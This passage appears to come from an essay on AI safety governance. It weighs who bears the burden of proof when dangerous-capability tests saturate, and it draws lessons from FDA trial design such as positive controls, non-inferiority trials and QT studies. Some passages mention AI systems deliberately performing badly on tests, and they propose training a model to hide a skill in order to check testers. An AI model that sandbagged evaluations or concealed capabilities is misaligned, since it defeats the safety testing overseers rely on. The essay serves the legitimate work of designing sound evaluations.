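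Kaplow applies similar reasoning to licensing, which resembles a conditional commitment because a regulator decides whether to allow a future activity. For a group of applicants, he compares how many would do harm with how many would not, how likely the evidence is in each case, and what society gains or loses by refusing permission. For a single model, these become the odds before the test, the likelihood ratio of the result, and the losses *M* and *F*. The company should act when the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio exceed *F*/*M*. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules can take this form, imposing liability or prohibition once the evidence is strong enough.

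The table applies the rule to a developer that starts at 20%, using the same invented pass rates for the original and saturated tests as before. The loss from a missed trigger is 20 in both of the last two columns.

| Test result | Chance of danger | Add safeguards if a false alarm costs 1? (bar 5%) | Add safeguards if a false alarm costs 10? (bar 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the original test | 1.4% | No | No |
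| Passed the original test | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Failed the saturated test | 11% | Yes | No |
| Passed the saturated test | 21% | Yes | No |

The original test determined what the developer should do, whether safeguards were cheap or expensive. The saturated test does not affect the decision, because the developer should add cheap safeguards and leave out expensive ones whatever the result.

A low bar also produces many false alarms. If a company acts every time it sees a 21% chance of danger, roughly four out of five alarms will be false. This conflicts with OpenAI's aim of tests whose alarms are mostly correct. The company can reasonably accept the false alarms if each one causes little disruption, but it should tell its staff and the public to expect them, because otherwise people will see each one as evidence that the rule is broken.

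### What the rule leaves out

The simple formula treats both mistakes as final, but a company can often correct a false alarm. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which it can never take back, and a decisive test will be ready in three months. Withholding a harmless model for a year would cause a loss of 10, so withholding it for three months causes a loss of 2.5. Publishing a dangerous model causes a loss of 20, whenever it happens. At a 21% chance of danger, the expected loss is 4.2 from publishing now and about 2 from waiting for the test. The developer should therefore wait, even though publishing was the better choice under the formula when the only alternative was withholding for the full year. This argument for waiting applies only if a decisive test is coming.

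The value of better evidence also depends on how much the safeguards cost. A perfect test would save the developer the expected cost of acting on its best guess. That is 0.79 units when safeguards are cheap, because the developer can add them and accept that they will probably be wasted, and 4.2 units when they are expensive. A company with expensive safeguards therefore has more reason to pay for a long laboratory trial, but a trial that gives an ambiguous result is worth much less than these figures.

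The rule also works only if somebody has settled how to count the losses. The company pays for most of a false alarm, in computing, staff and lost customers, while a missed trigger would mostly harm strangers. If the company counts only a tenth of that harm, *M* falls from 20 to 2 and the bar rises from 5% to 33%. The company could then follow the formula and still leave out safeguards that everyone else would want. A commitment that relies on this rule needs to state whose losses count.

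People who agree on how bad each error would be can still disagree on the probability that the trigger has been met. If safeguards are required at a probability of 5%, a pessimist who starts at 60% will add them after any result on the saturated test. A skeptic who starts at 2% won't add them after any result, unless a missed trigger is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. In Kaplow's analysis of licensing, which side starts with the burden of proof hardly matters, because the regulator weighs the same probabilities and consequences either way. The burden matters a great deal when there is no agreed probability, and when someone has to pay to produce the evidence.

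### Whether the developer should carry the burden

*Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on AI governance, would require companies to supply evidence that their models are safe and a government body to review it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence from drug companies. It opposes letting companies release any model in which outside auditors can find nothing wrong. The general argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have most of the evidence, they create the risk, and some of the possible harms cannot be undone.

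#### The developer has the evidence

A developer can test its model before anyone else sees it, remove the model's refusals, and search the training data for leaked test questions. Outsiders need the developer's help to do any of this. *Shifting the burden of proof* predicts that independent auditors will also have less money, less expertise and less familiarity with the models. If auditors carry the burden of proof, they will have to meet it with less knowledge of the model than the developer has.

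NASA's safety staff were in this position before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. They depended on the shuttle program for funding and could not do their own detailed analyses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the staff could either approve the program's engineering work or argue against it in meetings where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". Managers assumed the shuttle was robust because earlier flights had succeeded. A safety team inside an AI company could face the same problem if the group that builds the models controls its budget and data.

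A developer could be asked to show that the chance of danger is below 5%, without having to prove that there is none. Criminal courts don't ask for certainty either, even when a person's freedom is at stake. The usual objection is that nobody can prove a negative, which, taken literally, rules out only a standard of certainty. A developer can show that a model has a capability by getting it to perform the task once, but no number of failures proves that nobody could ever get it to succeed, as Karnofsky conceded in 2024. While models still failed easy tests, developers could meet a standard like 5% with little effort.

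The objection becomes much stronger once the tests are saturated. The developer may then have no practical way of getting below 5%, in which case a duty to prove safety becomes a duty to add the safeguards or stop. Some legal theorists hold that a party should lose if evidence one would reasonably expect is missing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is less convincing when the gap is nobody's fault. A developer therefore has no good claim to the benefit of the doubt if it skipped a feasible test, but has a better one if it ran every available test and none was informative.

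The developer's access to the evidence is a good reason to make it run the tests and disclose the results. Lawyers call this the burden of production, the duty to present enough evidence to avoid losing by default. If the developer has produced everything it could and the question is still open, ruling against it requires a separate argument about who should bear the remaining risk.

#### The developer creates the risk

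The developer chooses to build the model and earns money from it, while the people a weapon might kill have not agreed to the risk. It seems fair that whoever introduces a hazard should bear the consequences of doubt about it. This could also encourage better testing, because a company that must add safeguards only after someone proves danger has no financial reason to build a test that could prove it. If doubt counts against the company, a more informative test could save it money. Kaplow recognizes that licensing decisions can influence what people do beforehand as well as what they are allowed to do afterward, and this incentive would be an example.

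But safeguards against biological misuse also burden people other than the developer. They can block a vaccine researcher or a student with an ordinary question, neither of whom created the risk. Kaplow calls the discouragement of harmless conduct "chilling" and treats it as the main drawback of a low threshold, apart from the direct costs of running the system. Doctors who fear being sued, for instance, may avoid high-risk patients. Similarly, a developer that fears missing a trigger may block questions about whole areas of biology.

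These drawbacks belong in *F*, where they raise the probability of danger needed to justify the safeguards. If they are large enough, a 21% chance will not be sufficient. They are a weaker objection to giving the developer the burden of proof, because the developer is best able to reduce them. It can train more precise refusals or give verified researchers wider access, and outsiders can't do either. Giving the developer the burden also gives it a reason to find safeguards that bother fewer people.

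#### Some harms cannot be undone

A company can remove a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, but it cannot recall stolen weights or reverse an epidemic. *Shifting the burden of proof* considers higher stakes, comparing the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with getting safe AI "a few years or decades" later. On those assumptions, *M* is so much larger than *F* that even a very small chance of danger would justify caution.

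That comparison understates the harm of the delay. If AI would have helped cure a disease, the patients who die during the delay are also a permanent loss. A delay of decades would make *F* very large. The premise better fits the safeguards that most conditional commitments require, such as stronger security and monitoring, because these add expense without withholding the technology from everyone.

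Rivals are a more serious difficulty. If another company sells an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so the careful developer's safeguards prevent less harm. Suppose this lowers *M* from 20 to 4, and the loss of customers doubles *F* from 1 to 2. The chance of danger needed to justify safeguards then rises from 5% to 33%. A 21% chance no longer calls for them, although the model and the evidence about it haven't changed.

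The flaw in this reasoning is that if five companies all adopt it, each can point to the other four, and all five then release unprotected models that none of them would have released alone. The developer should also have to show that the rival's model is as capable, that it is available to the same attackers, and that the safeguard in question loses its value as a result, because the objection depends on all three. The objection is a better argument for a law that binds every company than for putting the burden on the public, and it is strongest against voluntary promises, which bind only the companies that make them.

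### The case for waiting for evidence of danger

The opposite view is that restrictions should require positive evidence. If inventors had always had to prove their technologies safe, they might have abandoned many useful ones. Karnofsky starts from a similar presumption. In *We're not ready* (2023), he wrote that his strong default is to think that progress is good and that worries about it "will tend to be overblown". He made an exception for AI because it could transform the world so rapidly. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

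Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of conditional commitments, makes the best case for waiting. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that a very good policy of this kind could reduce the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. His main reason was that stronger signs of dangerous capabilities will probably appear before anything catastrophic happens. Companies could respond to those signs with protective measures, and pause if the measures were clearly inadequate. If he is right, companies can wait for evidence and still act before a disaster, and no one has to bear the burden of safeguards against dangers that never appear. One reader called the tenfold estimate "wild", arguing that much of the outcome depends on how hard the underlying problems turn out to be.

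The newsletter Transformer presented the same idea as an answer to people who wanted "evidence-based" AI policy. Under if-then commitments, it wrote, "no rules kick in until we have evidence that they should". Until then, companies only have to make plans and test their models. Transformer also criticized the stricter view that regulators should wait until AI has helped someone make a weapon, because society would rather never obtain that evidence. The relevant evidence is therefore about what models can do, collected before anyone uses them to cause harm.

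Skeptics can accept a promise that requires little of developers unless dangerous capabilities appear. They would object to a rule that requires expensive safeguards on the basis of doubt alone, because saturated tests could make that rule take effect almost immediately. Putting the burden of proof on developers may therefore reduce the agreement that made these commitments attractive in 2023.

Christiano's case depends on whether companies can interpret the warning signs. In 2026, Anthropic had many signs but could not tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds. If "evidence of danger" means proof that a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic did not have it, and a company that waited for proof would have done nothing. If it means signs strong enough that a sensible person would take precautions, Anthropic may have had it. Christiano's forecast of earlier warnings is compatible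 with acting on an ambiguous result, and arguably supports doing so, since an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time to prevent a catastrophe.

### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

People in AI safety argued about the burden of proof almost as soon as the first conditional commitments appeared. On October 31, 2023, the day before a British summit on AI safety, Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the companies' policies in the institute's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He welcomed the idea that companies would note the conditions under which they would pause, but he thought they had chosen the wrong default. They were promising to keep going unless they saw danger, which he called "a clear recipe for disaster". He wanted them to promise not to build larger models unless they really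 needed to, and to list what would show that need.

A LessWrong commenter on *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* worried that if governments copied the companies' approach, they could "lock-in an incorrect burden of proof", under which developers could keep scaling until auditors showed clear signs of danger and proved that the safeguards were insufficient. The commenter said that other high-risk industries do the opposite, and wanted ARC Evals, which later became METR, to say publicly that developers should supply affirmative evidence of safety and that the absence of dangerous capabilities was not enough.

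Another participant agreed that putting the burden of proof on scaling was safer and probably appropriate, but objected that evidence that larger models are safe might come only from building them, which the rule would forbid until the evidence existed. The participant also applied the worry about lock-in to the rule itself, which might produce the right decision now and the wrong one later if it were adopted for the wrong reasons. It would therefore be better to improve the system for evaluating risk than simply to switch the burden.

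The circularity is worst for a complete ban on scaling. A developer that must prove safety before release can still train and study the model under tight security. It can also move in small steps, using evidence from each model to justify a slightly larger one. These options don't help if training the model is itself dangerous, which is what Soares believed about AI that approaches or exceeds human intelligence.

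The critics were also describing a defect that few people could see in 2023. A company that tested its model, watched it fail, and concluded that it was safe had in effect carried the burden of proof, whatever its policy said. The same policy could be read as requiring the company to show safety or as allowing it to continue until someone showed danger. As long as the tests worked, both readings usually led to the same decision. They led to different decisions only when models began to pass. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, another critique from 2023, argued that in risk management "we don't know" counts as a failure. But it didn't rely only on shifting the burden. In response to the objection that people who allege danger should prove it, it argued that there was already plenty of evidence.

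### Making developers defend their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, made a more practical proposal in 2024. A developer that uses test results to argue that a model is safe should publish and justify the assumptions behind the argument. Outside experts would review the justifications. Regulation could halt development if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify the assumptions to a standard of "very high probability".

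For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the testers considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. To predict the abilities of future models, the developer must make several more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough to catch and that no sudden jump in ability will make a model dangerous before those signs appear.

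This makes the demand to prove a negative more manageable. The developer has to defend a list of specific claims rather than show directly that no one could ever misuse the model, and a reviewer can reject one of these claims without proving that the model is dangerous. If the developer says that its testers found the model's full abilities, the reviewer can ask whether the testers gave it the tools that a real attacker would use.

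A regulator that applied the proposal strictly would stop much of the work on AI systems that act on their own, even if no test had shown any danger. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse by people, though it would take considerable expertise. But they see no current way to justify several of the assumptions about systems that act on their own, because such a system might find a route to harm that no human tester imagined or deliberately perform badly on the test.

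The assumptions also wouldn't help with a saturated test. They explain when a model's failure on a test is reassuring, but if the model passes, the developer has no failure to rely on. The developer would need another argument, such as evidence that its safeguards work even if the model is dangerous, and would have to defend that argument's assumptions too.

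## Drug trials that could no longer show a difference

In the United States, the burden of proof is on the drug company, which must show that a new drug is safe and effective before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it onto the market. But even a large, careful trial may be unable to distinguish a drug that works from one that doesn't. In the 2000s, the FDA found this defect in a whole group of antibiotic trials.

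### Assay sensitivity

"Assay sensitivity" is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The standard account is FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of a guideline that regulators and drug companies developed through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH).

Assay sensitivity matters most when a company does not compare its drug with a placebo. A superiority trial aims to show that a drug is better than a placebo or another treatment. If it lacks assay sensitivity, an effective drug looks useless and the company fails to get approval. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Companies use this design when giving patients a placebo would be unethical, as with many serious infections. If such a trial lacks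 assay sensitivity, a useless drug looks as good as the established one, and the FDA may approve it.

Suppose an established antibiotic cures 80% of patients and a placebo cures 50%. A company shows that its new drug's cure rate is at most 10 percentage points below the old drug's. The new drug therefore cures at least 70%, well above the placebo rate. Now suppose that most patients in the trial had only a cold, and that 80% of all the trial's patients would have recovered on a placebo. Both drugs have a cure rate of 80%, but the new one may have done nothing. The company had no placebo group, so it cannot tell from its results which situation it is in. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) calls similar results "meaningless" if the established drug did not have its expected effect.

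The 10 points in this example are the non-inferiority margin, the shortfall that the trial is designed to rule out. The margin cannot be larger than the smallest benefit over placebo that the established drug reliably provides. Otherwise, a new drug could meet the margin and have no effect. The company has to estimate that benefit from earlier trials, and the FDA accepts the comparison only if similar trials regularly detected the benefit and the new trial was run in much the same way.

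A trial can miss a real difference between two drugs because, among other reasons, patients may not take their pills or may not have the disease. Patients may also tend to recover without treatment, which leaves little room for a drug to help. This last problem resembles a saturated AI test, because a recovery is weak evidence that the drug worked when almost everyone recovers.

The design of the trial also affects how hard a company tries to avoid such errors. Carelessness usually hurts the company in a superiority trial because it hides the benefit the company wants to show, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help by making the drugs look alike. The FDA notes that companies still have some reason to be careful in non-inferiority trials, since errors that make the measurements noisier also make it harder to rule out that the new drug is unacceptably worse.

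Even if each comparison is sound, drugs can become steadily less effective when each new one becomes the standard for the next. If a placebo cures 50% of patients and the first drug cures 80%, a second drug could cure 71%, a third 62% and a fourth 53%, each within 10 points of the one before. GAO calls this "biocreep". An AI developer could make the same mistake by arguing that each new model is safe because it is only slightly more capable than the last.

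### Failed trials and negative trials

The FDA lists depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions for which even effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo. It has no doubt that the standard treatments work, because many good trials have shown an effect. But patients on a placebo often improve a great deal, by amounts that vary from trial to trial, so any one trial may fail to detect the drug's benefit.

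To check whether a trial can detect a drug's effect, researchers can add a third group alongside the patients who get the new drug and those who get a placebo. The third group gets a positive control, an established drug known to produce the effect.

| Established drug against placebo | New drug against placebo | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The new drug works |
| Better | No better | A negative trial, which is evidence against the new drug |
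| No better | No better | A failed trial, which is little evidence either way |

A trial of the herbal remedy St. John's wort, published in 2002 by the Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group, shows how much the third group matters. The researchers randomly assigned 340 people with major depression to the herb, a placebo or the approved antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft). After eight weeks, about 24% of the herb group had responded fully, compared with 25% of the sertraline group and 32% of the placebo group. Neither treatment beat the placebo on the main depression scale, although sertraline did better on a secondary measure.

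With all three groups, the researchers could see that the trial had failed to detect the benefit of sertraline, an approved antidepressant that other trials had shown to be effective, so it could not settle whether St. John's wort works. Without the sertraline group, the results would have looked like evidence that the herb doesn't work, and without the placebo group, they would have looked like evidence that it works as well as sertraline.

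### Antibiotics for infections that clear up without them

The same weakness affected the non-inferiority trials used to approve antibiotics for acute bacterial sinusitis and for flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Many patients with these conditions recover without antibiotics, so two drugs can have similar cure rates even if neither helps. GAO examined 175 applications for new kinds of drugs from fiscal years 2002 through 2009 and found non-inferiority trials in 43 of them, many for drugs against infections. The FDA approved 18 of the 43 on the basis of those trials.

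#### Ketek

The antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek, is the best-known case. The FDA's commissioner at the time described its history to Congress while defending the agency's decisions (von Eschenbach, 2007). The manufacturer applied for approval in February 2000. The following year, an advisory committee accepted that Ketek was about as effective as other antibiotics for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis, but recommended approving it only for pneumonia. The committee wanted more evidence for the two milder conditions because the drug might harm the liver, heart and vision.

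The company responded with a safety study of about 24,000 patients at about 1,800 sites. FDA inspectors found problems with the data, and the agency eventually disregarded the study because the company's monitoring had failed to detect the problems. The FDA relied instead on other trials and on safety reports from countries where patients had used the drug an estimated 3.7 million times.

The FDA already had reason to doubt that similar cure rates were enough. In October 2003, members of its advisory committee said that sinusitis trials should show superiority to a placebo, according to Pink Sheet's *Sinusitis Trials Should Use Superiority Instead Of Non-Inferiority Design*. Five months later, the FDA approved Ketek for all three conditions.

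In January 2006, doctors published three cases of serious liver damage in patients who had taken Ketek, including one death. At a joint meeting that December, two advisory committees concluded that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks for pneumonia but not for sinusitis or bronchitis. On February 12, 2007, the FDA removed those two uses from the label and kept the drug on the market for mild to moderate pneumonia, according to its *Questions and Answers on Ketek (telithromycin)* (2007).

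Ketek's risk to the liver was much the same whichever infection a patient had, but the evidence of benefit differed. Antibiotics clearly help people with bacterial pneumonia, so a drug that works about as well as the others must also help. In sinusitis, the same finding was compatible with no benefit at all, so even a rare injury could outweigh any benefit. Ketek is an imperfect example of a failed test, because the liver injuries and the discredited safety study also put pressure on the agency.

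#### New trials and old approvals

The FDA was already changing its approach. In September 2006, an advisory panel rejected another antibiotic, Factive, for sinusitis. According to the trade publication BioWorld, its maker had relied on multiple non-inferiority trials. In an October 2007 notice, the FDA recommended superiority trials for sinusitis (FDA, 2007). By November 2010, it had concluded that it could not define a non-inferiority margin for sinusitis, bronchitis flare-ups or middle-ear infections, because nobody had a reliable estimate of how much antibiotics helped (FDA, *Antibacterial Drug Products*, 2010). It continued to accept non-inferiority trials for more serious infections, such as pneumonia, where such estimates existed.

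The change also applied to trials that companies had already started or finished. A company can ask the FDA to review a trial's design in advance through a special protocol assessment. In 2010 the FDA told companies to re-examine their non-inferiority trials, even those it had already reviewed this way, and warned that its earlier commitments might no longer be valid. A company could therefore follow a plan the FDA had agreed to and still have to run another trial.

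The FDA was less strict with antibiotics already on the market. It did not plan to ask for superiority trials of these drugs unless a safety concern arose, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Antibiotic Efficacy Rereview Would Be Triggered Only By Safety Issues*. This spared the agency from reopening many old approvals, but doctors could keep prescribing drugs with the same gap in their evidence.

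The lack of evidence also made a better test possible. Giving patients a placebo is unethical if it withholds a treatment known to prevent serious harm. But in *Acute Bacterial Sinusitis* (2012), the FDA noted that several placebo-controlled trials had found no effect of antibiotics on sinusitis, and that antibiotics carry their own risks. It concluded that new placebo trials would be ethical, particularly if patients who got worse could switch to an antibiotic. Companies could therefore replace the uninformative comparison with a placebo trial instead of arguing about how to interpret it.

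### A heart test with a positive control

Regulators also use trials to rule out harm, which is closer to what AI developers do. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and reset, as measured on an electrocardiogram. A longer interval can lead to torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that can cause sudden death. The rhythm is so rare that a drug's trials may never produce a case, even if the drug is dangerous, so companies measure the QT interval instead.

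International regulators and drug companies agreed on a standard method in ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). In a "thorough QT study", researchers usually give healthy volunteers the drug and a placebo, and test doses well above the normal one if this is safe. They find the time after dosing when the drug lengthens the QT interval most compared with the placebo. The study is negative only if the upper end of the confidence interval around that effect is below 10 milliseconds. A negative result gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds.

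Suppose a study estimates an effect of 4 milliseconds with a standard error of 2. The upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 2, or about 7.3, so the study is negative. If a smaller study finds the same 4 milliseconds with a standard error of 4, the upper bound is about 10.6, so the study is positive. The drug may be no more dangerous, but the company has not ruled out the danger. A company therefore has a reason to pay for a precise study.

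A precise study can still miss real effects, because a faulty way of reading ECGs could give a reassuring result for every drug. ICH therefore recommends a positive control that lengthens the interval by about 5 milliseconds. It asks companies that omit the control to justify the omission and show the study's sensitivity in another way. If the study detects the control's effect, it could have detected a similar effect of the new drug.

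A good positive control has an effect close to the smallest one that matters. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026, revised in October) warns that detecting a very large effect may not show that a study can detect one of 5 milliseconds. Researchers can address this by also checking the control when its effect is weaker. The control's effect should also be about as large as in other studies, because an unusually small one suggests the study is underestimating QT effects in general.

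A company can leave out the positive control if it has data at a high enough exposure, commonly twice the highest level expected in patients, including those whose bodies clear the drug slowly. The wide safety margin partly offsets doubt about the study's sensitivity.

#### What happens after a positive result

A positive study leads to more ECG monitoring in later trials, especially for people at higher risk, such as those with heart failure or low potassium. It does not block the drug or show that it is dangerous. ICH wrote that drugs with an average effect of about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade de pointes, while those above 20 are substantially more likely to cause dangerous rhythms. The evidence on drugs in between was inconclusive. Extra monitoring is a modest burden compared with sudden deaths, so the error-cost rule supports requiring it even though many drugs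 with positive studies will prove harmless.

Some drugs, including many cancer treatments, are too toxic to give to healthy volunteers. For these, the FDA recommends combining laboratory and animal studies with the best ECG data the company can collect from people and a review of heart problems in its trials. If the laboratory evidence does not show a low risk and the company had no positive control, the agency is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect. But if the upper bound on the effect is below 10 milliseconds, it accepts that an average effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely.

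### Two limits for diabetes drugs

The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs went further and specified what a company had to do if its results were unclear. The agency had been approving these drugs because they lowered blood sugar, but an analysis of the widely used drug rosiglitazone had suggested that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, describe that experience as the main reason for the rule.

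Under FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on its drug and patients in a control group. The result is a risk ratio, where 1 means equal risk and 1.3 means 30% more. What the company had to do next depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs more safety data before it applies for approval |
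| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but generally requires a later trial to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA can approve the drug, generally without a later cardiovascular trial |

The FDA still had to find that the drug's overall benefits outweighed its risks, and it considered the estimated ratio as well as the upper limit. A ratio of 1.5 with an upper limit just under 1.8 would meet the numerical test, but the interval would run from about 1.25 to 1.8, entirely above 1. That would be evidence of harm, and the FDA wrote that such a result "would not be reassuring".

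Statistics explain why the FDA used two limits. The width of the interval depends mainly on how many heart attacks, strokes and deaths occur during the trials. If a drug has no effect on risk and the two groups are equal in size, a standard formula gives the number of events a company needs for a 90% chance of getting the upper end below a limit *L*:

events ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *L*)²

A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 611, five times as many. The FDA let patients use a drug once the company had ruled out the largest risks, and made the company finish the work later. Demanding all the evidence before approval would have delayed every new drug, and accepting only the weaker evidence would have left the smaller risks untested. The later trial was legally required under a 2007 law, which also required the company to submit a timetable.

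#### Why the FDA replaced the rule

By March 2020, none of the completed cardiovascular trials had found that a drug increased the risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow, such as heart attacks), and some had found a lower risk. The results led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular deaths, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But a large trial of another drug, saxagliptin, found about 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure than on a placebo, although heart attacks and strokes were no more common. The FDA had not designed its rule around heart failure, but the trial was large enough to reveal the increase.

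FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 rule and proposed a replacement. The agency's advisers had recommended requiring later trials only when a drug's earlier results gave reason for concern. The draft has no risk-ratio limits. It would instead require broad experience with each drug before approval, including at least 4,000 patient-years of use in late-stage trials, 1,500 patients treated for a year or more, and 500 for two years or more. Companies would also have to include hundreds of patients who had kidney disease, had heart disease, or were over 65.

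The rule may have been useful even though the trials found no added ischemic risk. Nobody knew in 2008 that they would find none, and companies may have abandoned some risky drugs because they expected to fail the test. But each reassuring trial made it less likely that the next drug would be dangerous, while the cost of testing it stayed about the same. The FDA relaxed its rule after trials had shown whether the drugs added ischemic risk, whereas Anthropic gave up on some of its capability thresholds in 2026 because its tests could not show whether a model had crossed them.

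### The Delaney Clause and the shrinking trace

A trigger can also fail because tests become too sensitive. In 1958 Congress passed a law on food additives with a provision named after Congressman James Delaney. The provision barred the FDA from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk.

In the 1950s, chemists could usually detect residues in food only at about one part per million or higher. Within a few decades they could often detect parts per billion, and sometimes parts per trillion. Laboratories also tested many more chemicals on animals, often at very high doses. The law set no minimum amount, so the limit in practice was whatever chemists could detect. As their instruments improved, that limit fell, and the same food could pass one year and fail the next.

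In 1962, Congress allowed farmers to give livestock certain cancer-causing drugs as long as an approved method found no residue in the meat. The FDA then had to decide how sensitive the method needed to be. It eventually treated a residue as absent if it would cause no more than about one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime.

For other substances, the courts did not let agencies make such exceptions. In 1987 a federal appeals court considered two cosmetic dyes that the FDA had approved under a similar clause for colors. The agency estimated that one posed a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 9 million, and the other 1 in 19 billion. The judges accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks.

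Pesticides caused the most trouble. The clause applied when residues in processed food exceeded the level allowed on the raw crop, which could happen when a manufacturer dried fruit or concentrated juice. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would permit such residues if the cancer risk was negligible. Opponents sued over four pesticides. EPA argued that modern science had made the clause outdated, but in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) another appeals court ruled against the agency, holding that only Congress could change the clause.

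The strict rule did not always make food safer. It could force EPA to reject a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. The National Research Council called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the clause. It required the EPA to find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to a pesticide, whether the food was raw or processed, and generally added a tenfold safety margin for children. Other additives remained under the clause, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in people.

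An AI commitment would have the same defect if it applied to any model that gave a novice any help with a weapon. A large enough trial could detect a tiny benefit, and an ordinary search engine might also meet the condition. The condition needs to specify how much help matters, so that a more sensitive test measures the help more accurately instead of lowering the amount that triggers the commitment.

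### What AI developers can borrow

#### Positive controls

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit from AI models, could have included a third group of novices who could consult an experienced virologist by chat. If that group had done much better than the internet-only group, the trial would have shown that good advice can help novices finish the tasks, and the AI group's result would have been more reassuring. If it had also done no better than the internet-only group, the trial would have failed in the same way as the St. John's wort trial, perhaps because eight weeks was too short for anyone to learn the work.

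A highly skilled coach might raise the success rate from 7% to 80%, but that would show only that the trial can detect a very large amount of help. Following the QT example, researchers would limit the coach's time or expertise until the coach gave about the smallest amount of help that should trigger safeguards. A developer would first have to define that amount, which Anthropic did not do in its threshold.

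Positive controls could also show whether testers can draw out a model's abilities. Researchers could train a model to perform a harmless but difficult task, train it to hide the skill, and ask a separate team to find it. If the team failed, its failure to find dangerous skills in other models would be little evidence that those models lack them. This check is especially useful because a careless test tends to make a model look safe, which gives an AI developer the same incentive to be careless as a company running a non-inferiority trial.

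A saturated test needs the opposite check, a model known to lack the capability, which serves as the placebo. An old model is a poor placebo because it is worse at everything, but a developer could train one that is as capable in general as the model being tested and has seen no detailed virology. If the placebo model also passed, passing would not show that another model was dangerous. Training it could be expensive, and the developer would have to confirm that it lacked the knowledge.

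Developers could also copy the practice of testing above the expected dose. They could give a model more computing power, better tools and more expert help than a real attacker is likely to have. If the model still failed, the result would be more reassuring than a failure under ordinary conditions, because it would allow for things the testers had missed. As with drugs, this works only while the model keeps failing.

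#### Middle zones and dated follow-up

Anthropic's virology tests already had a middle zone between ruling a capability out and ruling it in. The diabetes rule is a useful model for how to handle results in that zone. It specified which question the company's next trial had to answer and how precise the answer had to be, and the law required a timetable. An AI developer could likewise specify in advance the follow-up study, its deadline, and the safeguards that would apply until the results came in.

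The diabetes rule let patients take a drug while its later trial was under way, because the company had already ruled out the largest increases in risk. The developer would need to do the reverse and apply the safeguards while it waits, because a saturated test rules out very little.

### What drug regulators have that AI developers lack

Drug researchers can randomly assign patients to a treatment, which makes the groups alike in other respects. AI researchers can do the same when they study how much a model helps people, as Hong and colleagues did, but most trigger tests score a single model with no comparison group. Even in a randomized trial, the volunteers are not a random sample of the people who might try to build a weapon, and those people could be more skilled or more persistent than the volunteers.

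A drug also stays the same, so the results of a five-year trial still apply to the pill patients are taking when it ends. AI models are often out of date before a long study of them ends, as the laboratory trial showed, and even an unchanged model can become more capable when someone gives it better tools. A developer could handle the delay by keeping the safeguards on later models until a study cleared one of them, but the safeguards might then never be lifted.

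Regulators could also base their limits on drugs known to have caused torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, by comparing how much each one lengthened the QT interval. AI developers have no similar set of models known to be dangerous to check a cutoff against.

Drug companies also accept these rules because the FDA can refuse or delay approval if a company has not adequately studied a drug's effect on the QT interval. The FDA can also remove uses it has already approved, as it did with two of Ketek's. No American agency licenses AI models before release. If a developer's results fall in the middle zone, the developer itself decides whether to run the follow-up study, whether the result is good enough, and whether to release the model in the meantime.

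## Rules that treat an unclear result as a trigger

Under the FDA's diabetes rule, companies knew in advance what they would have to do if a result fell in the middle zone. A default-to-trigger rule does the same for dangerous capabilities, but more bluntly. The developer treats the trigger condition as met unless it has ruled the condition out. If nobody can show that a model is harmless, it therefore gets the same safeguards as a model agreed to be dangerous.

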